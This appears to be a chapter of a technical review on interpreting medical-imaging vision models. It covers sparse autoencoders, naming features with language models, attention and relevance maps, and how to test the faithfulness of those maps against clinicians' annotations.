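Linear probes and concept bottlenecks need a list of findings, so they miss anything the tester did not think of. A sparse autoencoder does not need a list. It rewrites a representation as a few active features from a large dictionary, and the tester then names each feature after what it seems to respond to. One feature may respond to pacemakers and another to slices through the pelvis. These names are guesses, so they need to be tested separately.

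### Why one number responds to several findings

Chest X-rays differ in thousands of ways, but a class token often has fewer than a thousand numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents each finding as a direction and learns many more directions than the token has numbers. The directions then have to overlap, so a single number changes with several unrelated findings. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) explains that the overlap causes little interference because any one image shows only a few of the possible findings.

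Suppose a representation has to encode three findings in two numbers. Fluid around the lungs adds (1, 0), a pacemaker adds (−0.5, 0.87), and a curved spine adds (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart. The first number goes up with fluid and down with a pacemaker or a curved spine, so it has no single meaning. But anyone who knows the three directions can tell which finding an image shows, if it shows only one.

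### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from the representations alone. Its encoder turns a representation z into a list of features f, and its decoder turns the features back into an approximation ẑ:

f = ReLU(W_e z + b_e)

ẑ = W_d f + b_d

The matrices W and the constants b are learned, and ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results. Training minimises

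|z − ẑ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

averaged over the training images. The squared distance is large when the features describe the representation badly, and the sum is large when many features are active.

In the example, let the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d be the three directions, and let the constants be 0. An image that shows only fluid has z = (1, 0). Its inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ReLU gives f = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (1, 0). The decoder would also return (1, 0) for f = (2, 1, 1), because the three directions sum to zero. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for (1, 0, 0) and 0.4 for (2, 1, 1), so training favours the description with one active feature.

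The penalty also makes features too weak. If the fluid feature has strength s, the loss for this image is (1 − s)² + 0.1s, which is smallest at s = 0.95 instead of 1. Abdulaal and colleagues avoid much of this shrinkage with a gated encoder, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features. In the BatchTopK version, the tester sets the average number of active features per image, so a complicated image can have more active features than a simple one.

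The method works less well when findings occur together. An image with fluid and a pacemaker has z = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right two features but at half strength. An image with all three findings has z = (0, 0), the same as an image with none. Real representations have far more than two dimensions, but the features may still be least reliable for very ill patients, who often have several findings at once.

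Abdulaal and colleagues trained their autoencoder on class tokens from RAD-DINO, the vision transformer for chest X-rays. The autoencoder turns each token's 768 numbers into 49,152 features, of which about 14 are active in an average image. The active features account for 84.3% of the variance in the representations.

### Naming features and testing the names

To name a feature, the tester collects the images in which it is strongest and looks for what they have in common. Abdulaal and colleagues automated this step. For each feature, they took the ten X-rays in which it was strongest, gave the radiologists' reports on them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, and asked it to describe the shared finding. Some of the names are medical, such as bowel obstruction, while others refer to deep brain stimulators, piercings or X-rays with inverted brightness. One feature responds to X-rays of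 women with no disease, so it mixes a patient characteristic with a diagnosis.

The instructions asked for one specific description, which a language model can supply even if the ten reports have little in common. A name can also fit some images well and still be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in DINOv2 that was active on pictures of Brazil, but the everyday photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps. A similar feature in CLIP, a model trained on images with text, passed a stricter check because it was active on Brazilian scenes but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A tester should likewise check that the images that most strongly activate a supposed pacemaker feature show pacemakers, that other images with pacemakers activate it, and that images with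 different implants do not.

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, put a number on how well names predict activity. They studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes radiology reports from chest X-rays, and extracted 16,384 features from the middle layer of its language model. GPT-4o named each feature after seeing 50 examples, half of which activated it. A language model then received the name and up to 200 new examples and predicted which of them would activate the feature. The researchers scored the predictions by

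F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of predicted activations that were real, and the recall R is the share of real activations that the language model predicted.

Only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. A score somewhat above 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a name is informative. A name vague enough to fit every example would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 if half the examples activated the feature. Bouzid and colleagues found that recall was consistently higher than precision, which suggests that many names were too general. The best-scoring names included changes to chest tubes, but also the use of the word "however" in a report.

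These figures don't apply directly to an image classifier, because MAIRA-2's middle layer combines images with text. GPT-4o also received only the text, so a feature that responds to something visible in the X-ray but absent from the text would get a poor name, and the true share of meaningful features may be higher. Still, Bouzid and colleagues scored almost every feature, while most researchers report on a selection, and their result shows why judging a dictionary by its best examples can mislead.

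### Anatomical features in CT and MRI scans

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on medical images so far in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They used 909,873 CT and MRI slices from 1,844 scans in TotalSegmentator, a public collection with labels for the organs in each slice, and kept all the scans from three of the ten institutions for testing. They compared BiomedParse, a model for biomedical images, with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision transformer. BiomedParse's representations have 1,536 numbers each, and DINOv3's have 1,024. As a control, they included an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights, like the untrained network in the probes for race.

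For each network, the researchers trained 32 Matryoshka autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, dictionaries of increasing size are nested inside one another. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the representation by itself, so its features capture broad distinctions, and the larger ones add detail. The version they chose for both trained models had four dictionaries, with 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features.

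The researchers then measured how well classifiers could predict anatomy from the representations and from the features. They also scored how consistently each feature picked out the same organs:

M = C × S

To calculate C, they took the ten images in which the feature was strongest. For each pair of images, they divided the number of organs that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. If one image shows the liver, spleen and stomach and another shows the liver, spleen and kidney, the result is 2/4 = 0.5. C is the average over all pairs. S is 1 if the ten images show only one organ and 0 if they show all 121 labelled organs equally often.

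| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Untrained BiomedParse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance the features reconstruct | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| AUC for anatomy, full representation | 0.907 | 0.912 | – |
| AUC for anatomy, sparse features | up to about 0.82 | up to about 0.85 | 0.606–0.651 |
| M, average of the ten best features | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |
| Descriptions that the judge ranked first | 70 of 100 | 83 of 100 | not tested |

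The ranges cover the 32 autoencoders, and the control's AUC range of 0.606 to 0.651 seems to cover them too. It is therefore fairer to compare the control with the trained models' sparse features than with their full representations. The gap between the control and those sparse features is still large. An autoencoder can reconstruct up to 91.5% of the variance in an untrained network's representations even though its features contain little information about anatomy, so a good reconstruction is not evidence that the features are meaningful.

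With only ten features, a classifier kept 87.8% of the full representation's AUC for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3. These percentages overstate how much performance was kept, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The ten-feature classifiers have AUCs of about 0.80 for BiomedParse and 0.75 for DINOv3, so they keep 73% and 61% of the full representations' advantage over guessing. Even the untrained network's AUC is 67% to 72% of BiomedParse's.

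The consistency score separates the networks less clearly than the AUC does. DINOv3 always scored above the control, but the ranges for BiomedParse and its untrained copy overlap, so in some settings BiomedParse's features were no more consistent than those random weights can produce. Slices from the same scan may also inflate the score. The average scan supplied 493 slices, and neighbouring slices show nearly the same organs. In DINOv3's largest dictionary, half the features at the finest level were active in about 152 images or fewer. Such a feature could respond to only one patient and still score well, unless the tester limits the number of slices per scan.

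#### Descriptions and the model that judged them

Wesp and colleagues named the 100 features with the highest M in each trained model. For each feature, they took the 20 images that activated it most strongly and selected the five most varied. MedGemma 27B, a medical model that processes images and text, wrote a description from these five images and from data such as the type of scan and the patient's age. In a separate run, MedGemma was given the same five images with the feature's own description and four written for other features, and ranked the five descriptions by how well they fitted the images. Random guessing would rank the feature's own description first for 20 features in 100 on average. MedGemma ranked it first for 70 BiomedParse features and 83 DINOv3 features, and its average rank was 1.48 for BiomedParse and 1.26 for DINOv3.

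This shows that the descriptions fit the images from which MedGemma wrote them, but not that they predict which new images will activate the feature, which is what Bouzid and colleagues tested. The alternatives may also have been easy to rule out, for example when the choice was between a description of a brain MRI and one of a pelvic CT. MedGemma both wrote and judged the descriptions, so it could have made the same mistakes about what a slice shows in both steps. The 100 features were also the most consistent out of thousands.

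The researchers left the untrained network out of this test because its features had scored badly on anatomy. They might still do well with this judge, because five similar CT slices of the pelvis will get an accurate description regardless of why they were grouped. Naming the untrained network's 100 best features in the same way would show how much of the 70 and 83 comes from training. DINOv3 would need its own untrained copy, since the current control shares only BiomedParse's design.

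#### Searching for similar images

Wesp and colleagues also used the features to search for similar images. They described each image by its five strongest features, retrieved the five closest matches for each of 1,000 test images, and scored the matches by the cosine similarity of their full representations. For BiomedParse, the average was 0.954, compared with 0.976 when searching with the full representation. For DINOv3, it was 0.831, compared with 0.895.

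The five features therefore preserve most of the similarities between images in the full representation, whether or not those similarities are clinically meaningful. If the full representation grouped images by hospital, a search that returned images from the same hospital would also score highly. Scoring the matches by the organs they show, or asking radiologists to compare them, would avoid this circularity.

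In a final demonstration, a language model selected features to match a written request for abdominal CT slices of an elderly patient. DINOv3's features led to images of the abdomen, while BiomedParse's led to chest images. Neither result shows that the features can find elderly patients, and the researchers tried only one request.

All these results concern normal anatomy, because the collection excludes pathological cases. A network can have a clear feature for the liver but none for a tumour in it. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

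### Disease features and clinicians' judgements

Most of the evidence on disease comes from pathology, where clinicians have also been more involved in the tests. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) studies prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by how the glands are arranged. Some tumours form sieve-like (cribriform) glands, for example, and more aggressive ones grow in cords or solid groups. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on UNI2-h, one of the pathology models from the neighbour tests. The autoencoder used a vector for each small patch of tissue instead of one for the whole tile, so each feature also has a location.

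The researchers reversed the usual order by starting with the names and then training features to match them. Panels of three pathologists had outlined each arrangement on small round tissue samples called cores. The researchers continued training the autoencoder on 812 of these cores, together with a layer that used the features to predict how many of the three pathologists had marked each spot. The layer could use only a limited number of features for each arrangement. The researchers named 69 features after six arrangements.

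The researchers tested the names by adding up the features for each arrangement and comparing the total with outlines from panels whose cores they had left out of this training. The AUC was 0.949 for cords, 0.899 for cribriform glands and 0.759 for poorly formed glands, but only 0.719 for comedonecrosis, a form of tissue death inside the tumour. Some individual features were less specific than their names suggest. Of the 24 cribriform features, 20 were most closely associated with cribriform glands, but only one of the five comedonecrosis features was most closely associated with comedonecrosis. Comedonecrosis often occurs with cords and solid groups, and the three share most of their features.

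The cribriform features also worked on biopsies from another hospital, with an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.822 for a network trained directly on the same outlines. There were only 21 patients, and the 95% interval for the features, 0.723 to 0.984, is too wide to show which did better. On 101 new cores, the features for the most aggressive pattern agreed with the maps of six pathologists at AUCs between 0.846 and 0.919. Switching off the named features also changed the predicted grades, which is evidence that the model uses them.

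This is better evidence for the names than a language model's ranking, since the pathologists marked tissue without knowing what the features responded to. But the extra training changed the features to fit the outlines. The result shows that UNI2-h's representation contains the information and that a few features can express it, but it doesn't show that an autoencoder would have found these features without that training.

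Features can also reflect the equipment used to digitise a sample. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used 8,141 prostate samples, each digitised in two ways, and trained an autoencoder with 3,840 features on the pathology model H0-mini. A linear classifier then identified the features that best distinguished the two versions of the same tissue, some of which were active on the empty background. The features that helped predict cancer recurrence responded mainly to tissue and overlapped little with the equipment features, so the autoencoder had partly separated the two kinds of information.

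Removing the equipment features helped only slightly. Witte and colleagues predicted relapse within five years on four sets of samples prepared or digitised in ways absent from the training data. The average AUC was 0.614 with the original representation and 0.610 after removing 256 features. It rose to 0.622 only after they removed 3,500 of the 3,840, and the AUC on thinly cut samples fell from 0.605 to 0.586. The researchers leave it to future work to have pathologists rate individual features.

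Few studies have asked clinicians to judge features directly. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) cites one in which pathologists interpreted the features of Virchow2 and used them to audit and steer the model. It also cites work that linked features of a pathology model to cell counts and, as a useful control, found no such features in a model for everyday images. Abdulaal and colleagues had a language model turn the names of an X-ray's active features into a report, and a radiologist judged the reports instead of the features. The radiologist corrected three systems' reports on ten X-rays without knowing which system had written each one. The radiologist changed or deleted 45 of the 59 sentences from the feature-based system, and three of the corrected errors were clinically significant. CheXagent, a conventional report-writing model, had eight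 clinically significant errors in 62 sentences. The numbers are small, and the results depend on the language model's writing as well as the feature names.

Researchers could test the names directly by showing clinicians groups of images without saying where the groups come from. Some groups would contain the images that most strongly activate a feature in the trained network, some would be chosen the same way from an untrained copy, and others would contain similar images chosen at random. If several clinicians independently gave each trained feature the same name, and could then predict which new images activate it, the names would have much better support.

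### Instability and other criticisms

Two autoencoders trained on the same representations can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found this in a 2025 study after changing only the random starting values, and Leask and colleagues argue that the features need not form a complete or standard set (both cited by Zafeiriou and colleagues). A larger dictionary may also split a feature for fluid around the lungs into separate features for the left and right side. Among the 61 best-named features in MAIRA-2, Bouzid and colleagues found seven apparent repetitions, including two features for a raised diaphragm.

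Zafeiriou and colleagues reply to this criticism with a stability test, in which they repeated the naming stage seven times, including three times with autoencoders trained from scratch. The AUC changed by less than 0.01 between runs for five of the six arrangements, but ranged from 0.719 to 0.860 for comedonecrosis. The names can therefore be stable even if the dictionary is not. But the pathologists' outlines guided every run towards the same result, so the test does not answer the criticism for features that a language model names afterwards.

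Instability weakens conclusions drawn from a missing feature much more than conclusions drawn from one that was found. A feature that reliably detects pacemakers in new X-rays is useful even if another run would have divided the dictionary differently. But a tester who finds no feature for the scanner can't conclude that the representation contains no information about it, since another run might produce one. Training several autoencoders with different starting values and sizes, and reporting which features recur, would make both kinds of conclusion more credible.

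The other main criticism is that autoencoders may find plausible features in networks that have learned nothing. Wesp and colleagues used a control to answer this criticism for anatomy prediction, but it doesn't cover the feature descriptions.

Autoencoders also lose information. Wesp and colleagues' features for DINOv3 missed between 16% and 35% of the variance in the representation, which could include information about a small lesion. This loss may not hurt performance. When Zafeiriou and colleagues trained the same grading network on the features and on the original vectors, the features did slightly worse on biopsies from the training source but better on two of the three cancer patterns at another hospital. A tester can check for missing findings by fitting a linear probe to the reconstruction error, z − ẑ. If the probe detects microaneurysms there, the dictionary has left out some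 of what the network encodes about them.

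## Comparing attention and relevance maps with clinicians' annotations

The tests so far mostly examine what a representation contains. To find which parts of an image a particular prediction depends on, researchers use relevance maps or attention maps. A relevance map is a heat map that assigns regions of the image a share in the prediction, while an attention map shows only attention weights. Either map may highlight the region a clinician would mark even if the classifier used something else, yet papers often present a map that highlights the lesion as evidence that a classifier is sound. Whether a map matches what the classifier used is called faithfulness, and it needs a separate test.

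### How the maps are made

Most of the experiments below use ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches.

To make the simplest map, the tester takes the class token's attention weights for the patches in the last layer, averages them over the heads, arranges them in the 14 × 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The weights alone don't show how much each patch contributes, because the network multiplies them by the patches' values. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.06 to the class token, while a patch with a weight of 0.4 and a value of 5 adds 2. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also warns that a patch can receive high attention without being important for the predicted class. The map also leaves out the eleven earlier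 layers and is the same for every diagnosis.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, combines all the layers. For each layer l, the tester averages the attention matrix over the heads to get A_l, then adds the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection. The tester multiplies the results from the last layer to the first:

rollout = (I + A₁₂)(I + A₁₁) … (I + A₁)

The class token's row of this product is the map. Suppose a network has two layers and two patches, one showing a lesion and the other background. In layer 1, the background patch gives all its attention to the lesion patch, and the class token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the class token gives all its attention to the background patch. The last-layer map highlights only the background patch, although that patch now carries information about the lesion. In the rollout map, both patches have a weight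 of 1.

Rollout still leaves out the values and the feed-forward steps. It also gives the skip connection and the attention step equal weight in every layer, although Raghu and colleagues found that the class token passes mainly through the skip connections in the first half of the network. Like last-layer attention, it gives the same map for an image whether the class being explained is "benign" or "malignant".

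Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each diagnosis. Its inventors designed it for convolutional networks, where each channel is a grid of activations. If y is the score for the diagnosis and A_ik is the activation of channel k at position i, the weight of the channel is its average gradient over the N positions:

α_k = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂y/∂A_ik

The map's value at position i is then

ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_ik)

For example, suppose two channels have weights of 2 and −1. A region with activations (1, 0) gets a value of 2. A region with activations (1, 3) gets 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the map doesn't show evidence against the diagnosis.

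A vision transformer has no such channels, so the tester has to choose a substitute. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each layer that could supply the activations, along with different ways of weighting the gradients. These choices produce well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one image and one ViT-B/16. Some highlight the object, while others look almost inverted. Using the patch vectors of the last layer can give a nearly blank map, because only the class token reaches the classification head.

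Wall and colleagues also examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only a method designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified their version or cited earlier work that adapted the method to transformers. If a paper doesn't specify the version, readers can't reproduce the map or know whether the researchers picked the most convincing one.

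Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, trace relevance backwards from the prediction. They assign a relevance of 1 to the chosen diagnosis and 0 to the others. At each step, they divide a number's relevance among the numbers that produced it, according to how much each contributed, and rescale the result so that the total stays the same. Every attention weight thereby gets a relevance R as well as a gradient ∇A, the rate at which the diagnosis score changes with that weight. For each layer, they compute

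Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and ⁺ replaces negative results with 0. They then multiply the layers' matrices together as in rollout.

This map takes account of the diagnosis, the values and the feed-forward steps, but it drops negative evidence and still combines the layers linearly at the end. On everyday photographs, the researchers masked the pixels with the highest relevance first and measured the network's average accuracy across the stages of masking. Lower accuracy means the map found more important pixels. Average accuracy was 17.0% for their method, 20.1% for rollout, 24.0% for last-layer attention and 34.1% for Grad-CAM.

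### Pointing game and intersection over union

To compare a map with a clinician's judgement, the tester needs an annotation, usually a box around the lesion. In the pointing game, the tester finds the brightest point of the map and counts a hit if it lies inside the box. The score is the number of hits divided by the number of images, so 40 hits in 50 images gives a score of 0.80.

The score expected by chance depends on the size of the box. This box covers 7% of a 224 × 224 image, so a random point would score 0.07 on average. If the box covered 60% of the image, a random point would score 0.6 on average.

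Intersection over union (IoU) also takes account of the size and shape of the highlighted region:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) computes intersection over union (IoU) by keeping the brightest 5% of pixels, drawing the smallest box that contains them all, and comparing it with the clinician's box. Suppose the first box covers columns 80 to 160 and rows 60 to 120, an area of 80 × 60 = 4,800 pixels. If the clinician's box has an area of 3,600 pixels and the two share 40 × 60 = 2,400, the IoU is 2,400/(4,800 + 3,600 − 2,400) = 0.4.

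This version is sensitive to stray bright spots. If one of the brightest pixels is in the top-left corner of the image, the map's box expands to 160 × 120 = 19,200 pixels to include it. The IoU falls to 3,600/19,200 = 0.19, although the rest of the map is unchanged. Small lesions also limit the score. The brightest 5% of a 224 × 224 image is about 2,500 pixels, so even a perfectly placed map can't score above 0.09 for a lesion with a 15 × 15 pixel box.

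### Four kinds of medical image

Chung and colleagues compared last-layer attention, Grad-CAM and the method of Chefer and colleagues on four image collections. The collections covered colon polyps, breast tumours on MRI, inflammation where the oesophagus meets the stomach (from Kvasir), and fractures or implants on bone X-rays. Medical experts drew boxes on 50 images with disease from each collection.

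The researchers trained ViT-B/16 from four starting points. One model started from random weights and learned only from the medical images. The other three had been pretrained on ImageNet, one with human labels, one with DINO, and one with MAE. DINO is a self-supervised method in which one network learns to match another's output, and in MAE the network learns to reconstruct hidden patches. Each cell in the table gives the model's accuracy, followed by the pointing-game score of its attention map.

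| Images | From scratch | Labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon polyps | 96.0%, 0.96 | 99.7%, 0.36 | 99.6%, 0.68 | 99.6%, 0.96 |
| Breast MRI | 74.6%, 0.18 | 78.9%, 0.30 | 78.5%, 0.52 | 79.8%, 0.36 |
| Oesophagus (Kvasir) | 69.3%, 0.98 | 85.3%, 0.88 | 85.0%, 0.96 | 85.5%, 0.82 |
| Bone X-rays | 70.2%, 0.40 | 80.6%, 0.94 | 81.0%, 0.90 | 82.2%, 0.76 |

The more accurate models do not get higher scores. Of the three pretrained models tested on bone X-rays, the most accurate has the lowest score, though all three are about equally accurate. Of the four polyp classifiers, the most accurate has the worst attention map, and the least accurate has one of the two best.

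On Kvasir, the model trained from scratch is right only 69% of the time but scores 0.98. The inflamed region often fills much of the image, so a map can hit the box without being precise, and the same model's IoU is only 0.36. Chung and colleagues report that the boxes on bone X-rays are often large too, but size alone can't explain the scores on those images, because the model trained from scratch scored only 0.40 with the same boxes.

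On breast MRI, the average IoU was at most 0.08 for every model and type of map. Small tumours may partly explain this, given the limit described above, but the maps also often missed the tumour, with a best pointing-game score of 0.52.

Fifty images leave considerable uncertainty. The 95% margin for a score p from n images is about

±1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

which is ±0.14 for p = 0.5 and n = 50. The score of 0.52 is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.38 to 0.66. On bone X-rays, the scores of 0.94, 0.90 and 0.76 correspond to 47, 45 and 38 hits. A difference of two hits could easily be chance, while a difference of nine probably is not.

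Attention maps did better than Chefer and colleagues' method on the pointing game for 10 of the 16 models and tied for two, but their method did better on IoU for all 12 pretrained models. Grad-CAM was usually the worst of the three, and it produced no hits on breast MRI for the model pretrained with labels. Chung and colleagues recommend replacing boxes with exact outlines of the lesion. They also found good and bad examples for every type of map, so a few selected pictures are weak evidence of how well a type of map works.

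### Bright spots in the background

Some attention maps have intense spots where there is nothing to see. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these artefacts to a few patch vectors about ten times as long as the others. Such vectors made up 2.37% of patch vectors in the largest DINOv2 model and occurred mainly where a patch looks almost the same as its neighbours, for example in a uniform background.

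Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to find out what these long vectors contain. A probe could determine a patch's position from 22.8% of the long vectors, compared with 41.7% of ordinary ones. But a probe identifying the type of aircraft in a photograph from one patch vector was right for 79.1% of images when given a long vector and 17.1% when given an ordinary one. The researchers conclude that the network discards the local content of uninformative patches and uses their vectors to store information about the whole image.

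A bright spot on such a patch therefore doesn't show that the classifier relies on what is visible there. Medical images often have large uniform areas, such as the black border of an X-ray, so a tester could easily mistake an artefact for a shortcut. An artefact can also turn a hit into a miss in the pointing game and lower the IoU, as in the example with the stray pixel. Artefacts may explain some of the low scores on colon polyps, though Chung and colleagues did not test for this.

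To remove the long patch vectors, Darcet and colleagues add a few learned vectors, called registers, that correspond to no patch. The network can store global information in the registers, and the developer discards them after the last layer. In models trained with registers, the long patch vectors disappeared. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and a method that uses its patch vectors to locate objects improved from 35.3% to 55.4%. Adding registers this way requires retraining the network, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to remove the long vectors from an existing model by editing the activations of the neurons that create them.

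*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeats Darcet and colleagues' work on more models. It confirms several of their findings but also finds long vectors in small models, whereas Darcet and colleagues had seen them only in the larger versions of DINOv2. In one DINOv2 model, it also finds bright spots in the attention maps at patches whose vectors have normal lengths, so checking vector lengths will miss some artefacts.

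A clean map from a model with registers can also be misleading. In the last layer of large models, the class token gives more attention to the registers than to the patches, according to *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025). For some images, it gives the patches almost no attention. A map of the patches alone then shows only a small part of the attention, so a tester should report what share the registers receive.

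### Newer comparisons with radiologists

Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026), in *Is our attention misplaced?*, report much higher agreement than Chung and colleagues did. They compared rollout maps from vision transformers with radiologists' annotations and found 94.72% agreement on chest X-rays and 96.96% on mammograms. For ResNet50, they instead made maps by covering parts of the image, and found 88.07% and 94.85% agreement. They conclude that the transformers' attention is not misplaced.

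The agreement measure makes high scores easy to reach because it counts pixels that the map and the radiologist both leave unmarked, as well as those they both mark. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity of the chest X-ray model imply that about 68% of its test images were healthy, and healthy images have no annotation. If the annotations covered 17% of each abnormal image, a blank map would agree on 100% of the pixels in healthy images and 83% in abnormal ones, for an average of 94.6%, almost exactly the transformer's score. IoU avoids this problem by ignoring pixels that both leave unmarked. The same transformer missed 39% of the abnormal chest X-rays, so its high agreement is also little evidence that it diagnoses well.

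In other studies, the design helps to produce the match between map and annotation. Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues classified lung nodules on CT scans with a network that combines convolutions and attention (*Multi-view attention-based deep learning for benign–malignant classification of pulmonary nodules*, 2026). In the cases they show, Grad-CAM mainly highlights the nodule or the tissue next to it. But they centred every crop on the nodule and gave the network the radiologists' outline of it. A useful control would be to shift the crop or misplace the outline and see whether the map still follows the nodule.

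Radiologists don't agree perfectly about where to look. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) reports an experiment that tracked the eyes of five radiologists as they each described the same 41 chest X-rays. The average correlation between their eye movements was 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. Eye movements differ from annotations because a radiologist also has to look at healthy areas to rule out disease. But these figures suggest that a map should be compared with several clinicians' annotations, and that its score should be judged against the clinicians' agreement with each other rather than against a perfect score.

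### Whether the map matches what the model used

To test a map's faithfulness, researchers remove parts of the image and check whether the prediction changes most when they remove the parts the map marks as most relevant. *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reports an early test of this kind on chest X-rays. Its vision transformer distinguished COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs with 95.4% accuracy. For 300 test images, the researchers repeatedly removed sets of pixels and calculated the correlation between the model's score and the average relevance of the removed pixels.

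A perfectly faithful map would have a correlation of 1. The average was 0.16 for Chefer and colleagues' method, 0.10 for rollout and 0.07 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of the image. For COVID-19 images, the best method scored 0.07. The correlations varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.18 for the best method, so a clinician could not rely on any single map.

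Rollout's score may also be too favourable. Because rollout gives the same map for every diagnosis, Komorowski and colleagues ignored the sign of its correlations. A useless map with correlations of 0.1 for half the images and −0.1 for the other half would average 0 with the signs included but 0.1 with them ignored.

Later studies favour Grad-CAM, which did worst in the comparison with experts' boxes. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared it with a version of rollout that weights attention by its gradients, using photographs of blood cells and ultrasound images of the breast. The most faithful combination was Grad-CAM with a model pretrained by DINO, although that model was less accurate than two of the other three. They state that Grad-CAM was better for all four models, but in their own results from removing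 the brightest pixels in each map, Grad-CAM identified more important pixels than rollout for only two of the four models on each dataset.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven types of map on breast MRI and found that the results depend on how patches are removed. It measured the model's average confidence as patches were removed from the brightest to the darkest, so lower values are better.

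| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Attention to patches blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

When patches were painted black, the best maps were barely better than a random order, probably because the painted images looked unlike anything in the training data. Blocking attention to the patches removes them from the computation without producing such images, and the best maps then clearly beat the random order. Last-layer attention and ordinary rollout scored 0.407 and 0.413, between the best maps and the random order.

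Much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from making a separate map for each diagnosis. When the researchers averaged its maps over the three possible diagnoses, its result worsened to 0.475, close to random. The classifier was right for only 57% of images, and the researchers did not test the method of Chefer and colleagues. The contrast with the experts' boxes may mean that Grad-CAM shows what the models use even when an expert would not mark it. But the studies tested different models and may have used different versions of Grad-CAM, so the cause remains uncertain.

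### Randomising the weights

A map can look convincing only because it follows the edges and bright areas of the image. To check for this, the tester replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and draws the map again. The network can no longer diagnose anything, so a map that stays nearly the same can't show what the network had learned. The tester can also randomize the weights one layer at a time, working back from the classification head, to find which layers the map depends on.

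Adebayo and colleagues introduced this kind of test as a "sanity check". Poolpol and colleagues cite it as evidence that some methods are insensitive to a model's weights or training labels. Arun and colleagues later applied weight randomisation to maps of abnormalities in medical images, and also tested whether the maps were repeatable.

Attention maps and rollout don't use the head, so randomising only the head leaves both maps unchanged while reducing the predictions to guesses. They can show how information reaches the class token, but not which part of that information the head uses. In the invented retinal network from the first section, the attention map would be the same whether the head used only the camera number or only the lesion number.

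Grad-CAM and the method of Chefer and colleagues depend on the head through its gradients, so their maps should change when the head's weights are randomized. This change is necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region. The models that Chung and colleagues trained from scratch don't provide this test, because their weights were random only before training.

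### When the map and the diagnosis disagree

A map can highlight the right place while the model gives the wrong answer. Barekatain and Glocker show an ultrasound image of a benign breast lesion that their model classified as malignant with 79% confidence. The Grad-CAM map was brightest in the centre of the lesion, where a clinician would also look. They suggest the model reacted to features such as an irregular margin, but the map shows only location. The same highlighted area could mean the model used the lesion's shape, its brightness or its texture.

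A classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass the pointing game in the same way. A chest drain often lies inside the region that a radiologist would mark as a collapsed lung. If the classifier detects only drains, a faithful map will highlight the drain and may well score a hit.

The pointing game can also count a miss when a model has used valid evidence. *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025) presents maps of CT scans that highlight a widened pancreatic duct, an important indirect sign of pancreatic cancer because a tumour can block the duct. If the annotation were a box around only the tumour, highlighting the duct would count as a miss. Annotators should therefore mark secondary signs as well as the lesion.

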